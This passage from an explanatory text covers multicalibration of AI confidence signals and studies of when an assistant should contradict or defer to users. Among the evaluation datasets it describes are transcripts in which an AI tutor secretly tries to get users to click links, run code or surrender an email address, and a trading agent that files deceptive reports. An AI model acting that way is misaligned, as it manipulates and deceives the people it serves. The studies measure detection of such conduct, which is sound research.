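Ordinary calibration requires a gap of zero at each level over all cases together. Multicalibration requires a gap of zero at each level in each group. No signal achieves this exactly on real data, so Detommaso and colleagues allow a tolerance *α*. If *P*(*p*, *g*) is the share of all cases that belong to *g* and have confidence *p*, then every group must satisfy

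Σ *P*(*p*, *g*) · Δ(*p*, *g*)² < *α*

where the sum runs over the confidence levels. Small groups get more leeway under this definition, because their shares are small. With *α* = 0.002, a group that makes up half of all cases can have a typical gap of about 0.06, but a group that makes up 1% can have one of about 0.45. A designer who cares about a rare group therefore has to look at its gap directly.

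### The repair algorithm

Hebert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm for repairing a signal. In the version that Detommaso and colleagues describe, it works on cases with known answers:

1. Round every confidence value to a fixed grid.
2. For each group and each confidence level, calculate *P*(*p*, *g*) · Δ(*p*, *g*)².
3. If the sum over levels is within the tolerance for every group, stop.
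4. Otherwise, find the group and level with the largest value, add the gap to the confidence of those cases, and go back to step 1.

This is repeated because repairing one group can disturb another that overlaps with it. Suppose some users in the example asked their questions in a language other than English. The assistant got 35% of the 300 non-English citation questions right and 87.5% of the 200 non-English capital questions. It got 60% of the English citation questions right and all of the English capital questions. The groups are citations, capitals and non-English questions, and the tolerance is 0.002.

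| Round | Group and level with the largest gap | Cases | Old confidence | New confidence | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Citations at 0.70 | 500 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.179 |
| 2 | Capitals at 0.70 | 500 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.148 |
| 3 | Non-English at 0.45 | 300 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.145 |
| 4 | Citations at 0.45 | 200 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.140 |

Round 3 moves the non-English citation questions down to 0.35. Only the English citation questions remain at 0.45, and the assistant got 60% of those right, so round 4 moves them up. The algorithm then stops. The non-English capital questions are still at 0.95 with an accuracy of 87.5%, but that gap is within the tolerance. To use the result, the designer stores the list of shifts and applies them in the same order to each new question.

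The algorithm always stops, because every shift lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero. Adding Δ to the confidence changes the squared error on the shifted cases from an average of (*y* − *f*)² to an average of (*y* − *f* − Δ)². The average of *y* − *f* on those cases is Δ, so their average squared error falls by 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². Over all cases, the Brier score falls by *P* · Δ². Allowing for the rounding, Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4/*α*² rounds.

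### Groups for language-model answers

Researchers first developed multicalibration for tables of data that already list attributes such as sex or race. Questions typed to an assistant don't come with such attributes, so Detommaso and colleagues had to create the groups themselves. In one method, they convert each question to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then cluster questions with similar numbers. In the other, they ask a language model yes-or-no questions about the user's question, such as whether it is ambiguous or requires high-school knowledge. The second kind of group is easier to understand, but the extra queries make each answer slower and more expensive.

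They tested both on six question sets with four open-weight models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. The basic repair algorithm overfitted because some combinations of group and level contained very few cases, and it corrected gaps there that were due to chance. On MMLU, its Brier score was 0.252, better than the original signal's 0.305 but worse than the 0.228 from a logistic rescaling that ignored groups. Detommaso and colleagues then changed the algorithm so that it repaired larger sets of cases at a time (for example, everything in a group at or below a given confidence), rescaled these instead of shifting them by a constant, and stopped once the error on separate data no longer fell. These changes lowered the Brier score to 0.225.

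Recalibration accounted for most of that improvement, and the groups added little. Detommaso and colleagues also measured calibration within 16 true MMLU topics, using groups that a language model had annotated. In law, the typical gap was about 0.36 before any repair, 0.10 after logistic rescaling and 0.09 after their improved method. Their method beat the rescaling on all 16 topics, usually by a similarly small amount. In religion, a simple method that replaced each confidence level with its observed accuracy beat both.

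Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, found a larger benefit. They had two 7-billion-parameter models write biographies of 8,541 people, then split the biographies into claims and checked each one. They formed 77 overlapping groups from the subjects' attributes on Wikidata, a public database, and from pairs of attributes. One confidence signal was agreement among samples from Llama 2. After logistic recalibration of that signal, the average squared calibration error was 0.00022 overall and 0.058 in the worst group, about 263 times as large. The ratio is so high partly because the overall error is nearly zero. Taking square roots gives a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.015 overall and 0.24 in the worst group. The latter is large enough to put many claims on the wrong side of a threshold.

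Their best method was a simple logistic regression that takes the original confidence and a yes-or-no input for each group, so each group gets its own constant. It guarantees only that confidence is right on average in each group. This is weaker than multicalibration because errors at high and low confidence can cancel. Even so, it reduced the typical gap in the worst group to about 0.08 and the overall Brier score from 0.152 to 0.143. A designer with little data could reasonably start with this method.

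### What group calibration adds to discrimination

Unlike an order-preserving recalibration of the whole signal, recalibrating within groups can raise the signal's AUROC, because it adds information about which group each case belongs to.

For groups that don't overlap and together cover all the cases, there is a minimum amount of resolution that a multicalibrated signal must have. Let group *j* have a share *w*ⱼ of the cases and accuracy *a*ⱼ, and let *ā* be the overall accuracy. If the signal is calibrated within every group, it is also calibrated overall. Its accuracy at each confidence level then equals the confidence, so its resolution is simply the variance of the confidence. That variance has two parts, the variance between the groups' average confidences and the average variance inside the groups. Calibration within group *j* makes its average confidence equal to *a*ⱼ, and the part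 inside the groups cannot be negative. Therefore

resolution ≥ Σ *w*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ − *ā*)²

For two equal groups with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.3, the overall accuracy is 0.6 and the minimum resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, which is the resolution of signal B in the earlier comparison. Signal A, the constant 0.6, has zero resolution, so it can't be multicalibrated for these groups. For capitals and citations, the minimum is 0.25² = 0.0625, which is how much the first two rounds of the repair lowered the Brier score.

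Small groups add little to resolution. If the accuracy of a group with share *w* differs from the overall accuracy by *d*, the variance between that group and the rest is *d*² · *w*/(1 − *w*). A group with 5% of the cases and an accuracy 30 points below average therefore guarantees a resolution of only about 0.005. Fixing calibration in such a group can matter a lot to the people in it while barely changing the overall score.

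### What it does not add

A signal can be calibrated within a group even if it gives every question in that group the same confidence. Suppose signal B gives 0.9 to every question on one topic and 0.3 to every question on another. It is perfectly multicalibrated for topics, and its AUROC is 0.81 over all questions but only 0.5 within each topic. Every pair of questions from the same topic is tied, so the overall AUROC exceeds 0.5 only because of comparisons between topics.

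The signal still gains 350, because contradicting users about one topic and never about the other is a good policy. But the signal would never vary for a company that used the assistant only for the first topic. Users asking about the second topic would get no corrections, although 150 of the 500 who disagreed with the assistant were wrong. A designer who expects confidence to pick out individual mistakes should therefore measure AUROC within each topic as well as across all topics.

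The pooled AUROC can also be too low. Suppose confidence is 0.6 for right answers and 0.5 for wrong ones on the first topic, and 0.7 and 0.6 on the second. Confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly within each topic, but a confidence of 0.6 belongs to right answers on the first topic and wrong answers on the second. With the same numbers of right and wrong answers as before, the pooled AUROC is only 0.67. Recalibrating without regard to topic would still give all the answers at 0.6 the same confidence, while recalibrating within each topic would raise the pooled AUROC to 1.

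### The user's own confidence as a group

Users can be grouped too, for instance by how sure they say they are. The earlier result of Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, that calibrated confidence can mislead among people who hold a view with a particular strength, rests on a small example. A person has to answer yes or no and has low, medium or high confidence that the answer is yes. A classifier then gives its own probability of yes. Six combinations occur equally often. The theorem leaves the probabilities open, but with 20% and 80% filled in, the share of cases in which the answer really is yes looks like this:

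| Person's confidence in "yes" | Classifier gives 0.4 | Classifier gives 0.5 | Classifier gives 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated, since each column averages to the number at its top. The person's confidence is informative too, because the rows average 20%, 50% and 60%. The best policy is to say yes in the 80% cells and no in the 20% cells, which is right 80% of the time.

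However, when the classifier gives 0.5, that policy requires saying yes if the person has medium confidence and no if the person has high confidence. Few people would think to become less inclined to say yes as they grew more confident in it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a policy monotone if more confidence from the classifier or the person never makes "yes" less likely. The best monotone policy here requires saying yes in the high-confidence case too, and is right only 70% of the time. They prove in Theorem 3 that in infinitely many situations the classifier is perfectly calibrated and every monotone policy still does worse than the best policy. An override rule with a single threshold is monotone, so no choice of threshold would make it match the best policy in those situations.

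Alignment rules this out. It applies to any two cells where both the person's and the classifier's confidence are at least as high in the second as in the first. The true share of yes answers in the first may exceed the share in the second by at most *α*, leaving aside a small fraction of cases. In the table, the worst violation is 80% − 20%, or 0.6. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that if alignment holds, some monotone policy comes close to the best possible one. When a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, that policy's accuracy is at most 2.5*α* below the best possible, or five percentage points when *α* is 0.02.

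Multicalibration on the person's confidence is enough for alignment. If the classifier is calibrated to within *α*/2 in each row, the true share in any cell is within *α*/2 of the classifier's number. So if one cell has a higher classifier number than another, its true share can be lower by at most *α*, even if the cells are in different rows. In the table, the repaired classifier would give 0.2 or 0.8 in each cell, and a single threshold of 0.5 would recover the full 80%.

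Calibrating the assistant's confidence within each level of the user's confidence has another advantage for an override rule. On a yes-or-no question, the user's confidence in "yes" also shows which answer the user favours. A signal calibrated this way therefore estimates *a*, the chance that the assistant is right given this user's disagreement, without assuming that their errors are independent. But the assistant has to know how sure the user is before it works out its own confidence, and current confidence signals usually depend only on the question.

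### Tests with people

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for the effect in 15,063 existing judgments by 471 people about paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and incomes. People with the classifier's advice discriminated better than the classifier alone only on the city photographs, and that task also had the fewest violations of alignment. The four tasks differ in many ways, though, and the researchers advised caution.

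Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then ran an experiment with 703 participants, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Each round used a pile of 65 red and black cards. A participant saw 21 of them, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and said how likely it was to be red. The participant then saw an AI's probability of red and could revise the guess.

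The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. For each probability it gave, there were two piles, one with a higher share of red cards than that probability and one with a share lower by the same amount. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which 21 cards participants saw. One group saw a fair sample, another saw a sample biased away from the AI's probability, and a third saw one biased toward it. The third kind of sample makes participants less inclined to guess red exactly when red is more likely than the AI suggests. The largest violation of alignment was 0.06 in the first group, 0.10 in the second and 0.20 in the third.

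When participants' first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the third. This shows that alignment can matter a lot even if calibration is perfect. However, the researchers produced these differences by changing the evidence people saw, which the designer of an assistant can't do.

A fourth group was closer to a designer's situation. These participants saw the same misleading cards as the third group, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI's numbers on participants' confidence, using data from 302 other people. The largest violation fell from 0.20 to 0.12. The share of best final guesses rose by only about two percentage points, both for participants who had started with the best guess and for those who had not, though the evidence was weak for the second group. The researchers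 suggest that finer confidence levels or more data might help more.

### What people know that the algorithm does not

A repaired signal can still give the same confidence to cases that a user can tell apart. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) look for such cases in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. They start with a class of algorithms that someone could feasibly use, and call a set of cases indistinguishable if no algorithm in the class makes predictions that vary with the outcome inside the set, meaning that the covariance between the two is at most *α* in absolute value. If a person's judgments do vary with the outcome there, the person is adding something that none of the algorithms can.

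They also prove that, within each set, a linear formula based on the person's judgment reduces squared error by at least four times the squared covariance between judgment and outcome, minus 2*α*, compared with any algorithm in the class. Suppose half the cases in a set are positive, and a person judges 70% of both the positive and the negative ones correctly. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.1, so, ignoring the 2*α* term, using the person's judgment lowers the squared error by at least 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

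Alur and colleagues applied this to chest X-rays of 500 patients, which eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists checked for a collapsed lung. The radiologists were no better than the algorithms overall. But all eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung in 148 of the patients (29.6%), and the radiologists correctly identified between 19% and 48% of the patients in this group who did not have one.

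Their published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the algorithms were right 72% of the time. With a threshold of 2/3, an assistant that relied on the algorithms would contradict any radiologist who disagreed. But the algorithms were right in 17 of the 35 cases where the first radiologist disagreed with them, 29 of 49 for the second and 7 of 15 for the third. All three shares are below the threshold, so the assistant should have deferred to the radiologist. The radiologists saw the same images as the algorithms, so the lower accuracy didn't depend on private facts about the patients. It may depend partly on the study's use of a majority vote of five other radiologists as the truth.

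*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, shows how quickly groups become too small. It covers emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, for whom a standard risk score uses nine facts. Grouping 2,893 patients by exact matches on all nine produced 669 groups, most with just a handful of patients. Using a class of simple decision trees instead produced seven indistinguishable sets. Physicians' decisions carried extra information within those sets, but adding the decisions did not significantly reduce the squared error over all patients (0.136 against 0.144).

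The seven sets were still useful for choosing a policy. In each, a hospital can admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician, much as an assistant can contradict the user, hedge or give way. One policy left the decision to physicians for only 14% of patients and admitted 54% of all patients who turned out not to need admission, compared with 77% when physicians decided alone. But it admitted only 97.4% of the patients who did need admission, and guidelines call for at least 99%.

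### Identity markers in medical questions

Differences between groups often arise because some groups ask harder questions. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, ruled out this explanation by changing only one sentence in each question. They gave nine models 2,364 medical exam questions about adult patients, adding statements such as "The patient is Catholic" or "The patient identifies as homosexual". They left out psychiatric questions and intended the added facts to be irrelevant to the answer. The confidence signal was semantic entropy over ten answers.

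| Model | Accuracy without the statement | Change with "homosexual" (points) | Change in Brier score | AUROC without the statement | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.21% | −1.35 | +6.0% | 0.801 | +0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.31% | −2.92 | +29.3% | 0.860 | −0.022 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.43% | −3.05 | +10.8% | 0.725 | −0.009 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.44% | −7.21 | +32.0% | 0.901 | −0.032 |

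Part of the drop in accuracy comes from adding any sentence. With "heterosexual" in the added sentence instead, accuracy still fell by 2.65 points for OpenBioLLM-70B and 0.80 for GPT-5.1, so the change of word accounted for about 4.6 and 0.6 points, respectively. The large percentage changes in the Brier score also start from low scores, such as 0.08 for Llama-3.1-70B.

Results for GPT-5.1 show why a designer should check both calibration and discrimination within groups. Describing the patient as heterosexual raised the model's AUROC by 0.037, while describing the patient as homosexual raised it by only 0.003. Its confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones better for heterosexual patients, on otherwise identical questions. Its expected calibration error barely changed in either case. Shifting the confidence for one group, as multicalibration does, could not have removed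 the difference in AUROC.

Some errors also came with high confidence. When Testoni and Calixto removed the answer options, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed one patient's kidney failure to liver disease. After they added "homosexual" to the case, it attributed the failure to HIV, which nothing in the case supported, and remained highly confident. An assistant that relied on that confidence to decide when to contradict users would contradict a doctor who had the right diagnosis. GPT-5.1 is now an older model, and the study included no models that reason before answering, so the size of the effect in current assistants is unknown.

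### Choosing the groups

The most useful groups are those between which accuracy differs a lot, if the assistant can recognize them when it answers. Groups based on topic, the language of the question, whether the question depends on recent events, or how sure the user is usually meet both conditions.

Calibrating within groups also protects against a change in what people ask. If citations rose from half of the disagreements to 80%, the assistant would be right only 55% of the time despite its constant confidence of 0.7, and contradicting everyone would lose 350 per 1,000 disagreements. A signal calibrated within topics would stay calibrated if accuracy within each topic stayed the same, and using it to contradict users only about capitals would gain 170. But Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only for questions like those in the calibration data, and not for questions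 designed to fool the model.

Checking calibration in more groups takes more data. With ten confidence levels, Liu and Wu's 77 groups would give 770 gaps to estimate, and some would look large by chance. Combining attributes increases the number of groups even faster, since ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations. For groups that don't overlap, such as levels of user confidence, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove a bound on the number of cases needed. Apart from a slowly growing factor, the bound doubles when the number of groups doubles or when the smallest group's share halves, and it quadruples when the tolerance halves. The bound they cite for the original repair algorithm grows about 45-fold when the tolerance halves. These bounds cover the worst case, and a designer will often manage with less data, but they still support checking a short list of groups that someone has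 reason to suspect are miscalibrated.

### Treating users by inferred expertise

The most tempting way to group users is by expertise. In the earlier calculation, an assistant that is 90% confident should contradict users who are right 60% of the time and defer to those who are right 95% of the time. An assistant could guess which kind of user it is talking to from their vocabulary, spelling or stated profession.

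Even if the guess is right on average, it can be unfair to individuals. A pharmacist who writes in imperfect English may be put in the 60% group. If she is right 95% of the time, she is right in 68% of her disagreements with the assistant, but the assistant contradicts her in all of them. A fluent writer who knows nothing about drugs gets no warning about a dangerous dose. Writing style also depends on schooling and first language, so a rule based on it could unintentionally treat people differently by class or nationality. Users can also claim expertise, which Ping and colleagues found makes models more likely to abandon correct answers.

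Ignoring groups can also affect them unequally. If an assistant's confidence is too high for questions in one language, using a single threshold will make it wrongly contradict speakers of that language more often. Testoni and Calixto make a similar point about deleting identity from medical notes. Identity can be clinically relevant, and a model may infer it from other details anyway.

One reasonable compromise is to use attributes such as language or religion to check the rule and find where the signal needs improvement, but to base the response to an individual on what that person says about the question. A user who cites a lab result or explains why a case is unusual has given the assistant evidence to weigh, even if the message is full of spelling mistakes. Stated certainty is weaker evidence, because some people sound sure of everything, but the assistant can ask why the user is certain.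 This compromise loses some accuracy when inferred expertise does predict who is right. That loss is easier to accept when asking takes little effort than when a wrong answer would harm a patient.

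## Testing confidence on real disagreements between people and models

Most published AUROCs come from questions that no user has disputed. An override rule applies only when the user and the model disagree, so a designer needs a set of disagreements with known answers. The simplest way to collect them is to have people and a model answer the same questions separately, then mark both against an answer key. Each question has four possible outcomes: both are right, only the model is right, only the person is right, or both are wrong.

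Two large studies from 2026, by overlapping teams, tested confidence on real disagreements between people and models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions from nine sources, including long reading passages, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. More than 420 people recruited online answered them. The researchers compared the most common answer among three to five people with the most common of 20 answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They dropped one source because the model got 98.3% of its questions right, and kept 952 of the remaining questions for testing.

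*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) followed in October, with 416 raters and 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions asked whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task, and others were about facts or customs. The researchers compared the most common answer among three raters with the most common of five answers from each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

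| Outcome | GPT-5-mini and raters (952 questions) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and raters (3,957 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 41.0% | 49.8% |
| Only the model right | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Only the person right | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.2% | 22.0% |

Xu and colleagues report the 8.9% for GPT-5-mini, along with the accuracies of the model (68.9%) and of people (49.9%). The other cells can be calculated from these three numbers if the 8.9% holds for the test questions.

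The two middle rows matter most for an override rule. When only the person or the model was right, GPT-5-mini was the one who was right 76% of the time, and Sonnet 55%. If a mistaken contradiction does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, GPT-5-mini should contradict all of these people, for a net gain of 279 − 2 × 89 = 101 per 1,000 questions. Sonnet would have a net loss of 99 if it did the same, so without a useful confidence signal it should always defer to the person.

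### The oracle ceiling

An oracle is a hypothetical rule that picks the right answer whenever the person or the model gives it. No other rule for choosing between their two answers can be more accurate. The oracle's accuracy is the model's accuracy plus the share of questions on which only the person is right. For Sonnet that is 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%, and for GPT-5-mini it is 77.8%.

Always trusting the same party, whether the model or the person, misses the questions that only the other got right. The oracle therefore beats the better of these two policies by the smaller of the two middle cells, which is 12.7 points for Sonnet and 8.9 for GPT-5-mini. If one party is almost never right when the other is wrong, even a perfect confidence signal adds little accuracy.

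Shared errors limit how much accuracy can be gained by choosing between a person's answer and a model's. Shi and colleagues' raters were right on 62.5% of questions, and Sonnet was wrong on 34.7%. If their errors had been independent, the raters would have been right where Sonnet was wrong on 21.7% of questions (0.625 × 0.347), instead of 12.7%. Still, the raters made a better second opinion than another model did. On the test questions, the correlation in correctness was 0.41 between people and the models, but 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. An oracle that always chose the right answer when one was available would reach 74.9% accuracy with the two models, and at least 78.1% with people and either model.

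### Choosing by confidence

Both teams then replaced the oracle with rules that use confidence. Choosing the model's answer corresponds to contradicting the user, and choosing the person's to giving way. The teams scored accuracy, so their rules treat wrongly contradicting the user and wrongly giving way as equally bad.

Xu and colleagues took the average confidence GPT-5-mini stated when it gave its most common answer and recalibrated it on separate questions. One rule was to choose the person's answer whenever this confidence fell below a threshold. Other rules also used the person's confidence. The best of these answered 69.3% of the 952 questions correctly, four more questions than the model alone (68.9%). The rules kept the model's answer at least 93% of the time.

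This result is weak evidence either way. The researchers estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an improvement as small as the one they saw, barely above the usual 5% chance of a false positive. They also warn that the participants were not experts and that the study tested only one model. Participants could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone, which may have made their errors more like the model's.

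Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, recalibration method and pairing of people with a model. In half of these, the raters had seen some help from an AI. For each combination, the researchers used whichever rule for choosing between the people's answer and the model's did best on the test questions, which makes the rules look better than they are. Even so, the rules scored on average 0.3 points lower than the people or the model alone, whichever was better.

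Pooling the datasets gives a slightly better result. On all 3,163 test questions, Sonnet alone was right 67.0% of the time and the best rule with unaided raters reached 68.0%, while the oracle would have reached 79.1%. This is compatible with the average of −0.3, which compares the rule on each dataset with whichever party was better there, sometimes the people.

In the Gemini results, the people were right and Gemini was wrong on 418 test questions. A rule with a fitted threshold on Gemini's confidence chose the people on 54 questions, including 15 of these 418. As an override rule, it would have contradicted nearly everyone. A simpler rule chose whichever group agreed more consistently, the five Gemini answers or the three raters. It chose the people on 86 of the 418, but it also replaced nearly 60 correct Gemini answers with wrong human ones. Comparing consistency was only slightly informative.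 When this rule sided with the people and exactly one party was right, the people were right about 60% of the time, compared with 49% across all disagreements in which exactly one party was right.

A confidence signal is guaranteed to do no worse than the better blanket policy only if it is calibrated on the disagreements where the rule operates, and these signals were not. Recalibrating on all the training questions together lowered the pooled ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the ECE within single datasets stayed at 0.14 to 0.18. An assistant that mostly handles one kind of question would have the larger error.

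### Why a decent AUROC can be useless here

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, which is typical for language models. But an override rule needs a signal that separates disagreements where the model is right from those where the person is right, and a signal can have a good AUROC over all questions without doing this at all.

In a hypothetical test, a person and a model answer 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones. Within each kind, their errors are independent of each other. The model's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

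| | Model's confidence and accuracy | Person's accuracy | Only the model right | Only the person right | Model's share of these disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 95% | 90% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| Hard questions | 60% | 40% | 360 | 160 | 69% |

This confidence has an AUROC of 0.75 over all 2,000 questions and 0.49 over the 660 disagreements in which one party is right. The model is much less confident on hard questions, but so many people get those wrong that it is just as likely to be right in a disagreement as it is on easy questions. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the model would defer to users on the questions where most of them need correcting.

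Something like this happened in Shi and colleagues' data on questions where at most three of the model's five answers agreed. When people and Sonnet disagreed on a test of cultural knowledge, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times. On a set of reasoning puzzles, Sonnet was right 17 times and people 11 times. When its confidence was low, Sonnet therefore had reason to defer to people on the cultural questions but not on the puzzles.

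A rule could correct for this by also estimating how likely the person is to be right, but that seems harder. Agreement among the three raters predicted whether they were right with an AUROC of only 0.64. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, trained to predict whether people would answer a question correctly, had an AUROC of about 0.61 within datasets.

On deception, GPT-5-mini's confidence did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Xu and colleagues computed this confidence in 39 ways, about half of them recalibrated, for 306 transcripts in which an AI might have been acting suspiciously. The model judged 76.8% of the transcripts correctly, but no version of its confidence had an AUROC above 0.523. On 191 low-confidence questions from all eight sources, the best version reached 0.81. That figure is probably inflated, because it pools sources on which the model's accuracy differed greatly.

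In one set of deception transcripts, an AI tutor secretly tried to get the user to click a link, run some code or hand over a researcher's email address. People and the model caught almost entirely different things. People noticed manipulation that the model missed, such as the tutor steering the conversation toward the email address, while the model noticed suspicious links.

### Better clues than confidence

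Patterns like these could help decide whether a person or the AI should answer, based on the content of the question. Shi and colleagues tested this by turning the earlier study's findings into written instructions for GPT-5.4 mini, which then made the choice from the question alone. On average, this did 1.1 points worse than using the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It gained 4.6 points on one deception dataset and lost 6.9 on cultural knowledge. The patterns from the first set of tasks mostly did not hold in the second, so a designer should be wary of reusing them.

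The two parties' answers were sometimes far more informative than their confidence. In one set of reports, from a simulated trading agent that had received insider tips, the raters were right in 31 of the 35 cases where Sonnet called a report deceptive and they called it honest. On one group of household robot tasks, Sonnet would have let the robot go ahead with 63 tasks that the raters refused, and the raters were right about 48 of them. Confidence would not have revealed many of these errors. On unsafe robot tasks generally, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases where the raters were right.

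The cultural questions asked people to mark each of several statements as true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one statement true, people won 96 disagreements and Sonnet won 23. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet won 133 and people won 20. A rule that favored Sonnet when it marked exactly one statement true, and people when it marked more, would do very well on this test, but largely because 93% of the questions had exactly one true statement. A designer who finds such a strong clue should check that it reflects how the model fails and not how someone wrote the questions.

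These counts come from reviewing the disagreements after the fact, and some of the groups are small. They are still a good reason to read disagreements as well as score them. If an assistant often raises false alarms about one kind of document, the designer can correct for it with the group calibration described earlier.

### Where choosing by confidence works

The clearest success is a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had people and an AI with a search engine judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini was accurate. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable judgements that agreed with the most common one. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, while a majority vote of the people, with about five or six ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time.

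Jain and colleagues used the people's answer when the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, a small but statistically significant gain. On the 280 sentences this rule covered, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The researchers chose the threshold from among those that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones, though using a range of other thresholds below 0.74 was also more accurate than using the AI alone.

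The researchers credit a fairly well calibrated confidence signal and errors that only partly overlapped. On high-confidence sentences, the AI was more accurate than the people, at about 92% to their 82%. On low-confidence sentences it was less accurate, at about 61% to their 71%. In the example of easy and hard questions, by contrast, the model was more accurate on both. Confidence can identify when the model should defer to the person only if the model's accuracy falls faster than the person's, by enough to change who is more likely to be right.

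Fact-finding also produced the best results in the later studies. On questions that required a web search, Shi and colleagues raised Sonnet's accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2% by combining its confidence with the raters', which is half of the oracle's ten-point gain. The raters alone were right on 80.4% of these questions, almost as often as Sonnet. Gemini was right on 89.2%, and combining it with the same raters gained at most 0.4 points. With one rater per question instead of three, the best rule still gained 4.6 points for Sonnet, which is encouraging because an assistant usually talks to one person.

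### Combining both confidences

Choosing by the model's confidence alone ignores how sure the person is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues used both the person's and the model's confidence in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). They had 145 people sort noisy photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high, and ran five image classifiers on the same photographs. They then fitted a statistical model of how people's and classifiers' confidence each relate to the truth and how they correlate with each other.

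On the noisiest pictures, combining a person's and a classifier's labels without any confidence was right 63.6% of the time. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 68.6%, adding the classifier's instead raised it to 70.7%, and adding both raised it to 72.2%. Correcting for the categories the person and the classifier each tended to confuse brought it to 74.8%. The classifiers' confidence helped more than the people's, perhaps because classifiers gave a probability for all 16 categories while people rated only the one they chose.

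These combinations worked partly because people and classifiers classified the pictures differently. The correlation between their underlying scores was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two classifiers. But a person paired with a classifier outperformed both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers only when the person and the classifier were about equally accurate.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, found that a much simpler method worked as well or better. For a choice between two options, each party's confidence counts as positive if that party picks the first option and negative if it picks the second. A logistic regression fitted on past cases multiplies each party's signed confidence by a weight, then adds the results to get the log-odds that the first option is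 right.

For instance, suppose the model has a weight of 2 and the person has a weight of 1.5. If the model picks the first option with confidence 0.6 and the person picks the second with confidence 0.9, the sum is 1.2 − 1.35 = −0.15. This gives a 46% chance that the model is right, so the assistant should defer to the person. If the person's confidence were only 0.3, the sum would be 0.75 and the chance 68%, just enough to contradict the person under a threshold of 2/3. The method therefore estimates the chance that the model is right given this person's disagreement, which is the probability an override rule depends on.

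Yáñez and colleagues asked neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models to tell real research abstracts from versions with altered results, then combined their choices using each party's confidence. Adding a human expert improved every team of models, although the experts were slightly less accurate than the models. When the researchers combined the choices without using the strength of confidence, adding an expert no longer helped reliably. They describe the confidence as well calibrated, but they tested whether accuracy rose with confidence, which is closer to discrimination.

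The neuroscience researchers deliberately chose models that were only a little better than the experts, because a far superior model would leave people little to add. The models date from 2023, and current ones would probably have a larger lead. In Shi and colleagues' study, the same kind of regression did no better than comparing confidences, probably because they fitted one regression to questions from many datasets, where the same confidence meant different things. The neuroscience study used a single task.

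A further obstacle is that an assistant often doesn't know how good its user is. Byun and Wilder study the mirror image of this problem, in which a person makes a numerical forecast and has a second forecast from an AI of uncertain quality. The mathematics is the same if the assistant makes the forecast and the second opinion comes from a user. Let *δ* be the smallest covariance that the second forecast might have with the truth, *γ* the largest covariance that the two parties' errors might have, and *s* the share of the variation in the first forecast that is noise. When *γ* is positive, using the second forecast is guaranteed to help only if *γ* is less than *δs*, and the largest guaranteed reduction in squared error is

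(*δs* − *γ*)² / *v*

where *v* is the variance of the second forecast. With *δ* = 0.4, *s* = 0.5 and *v* = 1, the guaranteed reduction is 0.04 if the errors are uncorrelated, but only 0.01 if *γ* is 0.1, and nothing if *γ* is 0.2. So even a modest overlap in errors can remove most of the benefit that an assistant could count on from listening to an unfamiliar user. It may still benefit, but it would need data on similar users to know.

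### From raters to users

The raters in these studies answered every question and saw exactly what the model saw, whereas users choose when to object and may know private facts about their own case. Apart from the neuroscientists, few participants were experts. These differences make the raters easier to contradict correctly than many real users. But the studies usually combined several people's answers, and a single person is less accurate. Xu and colleagues' participants were right 43.5% of the time individually and 49.9% by majority vote.

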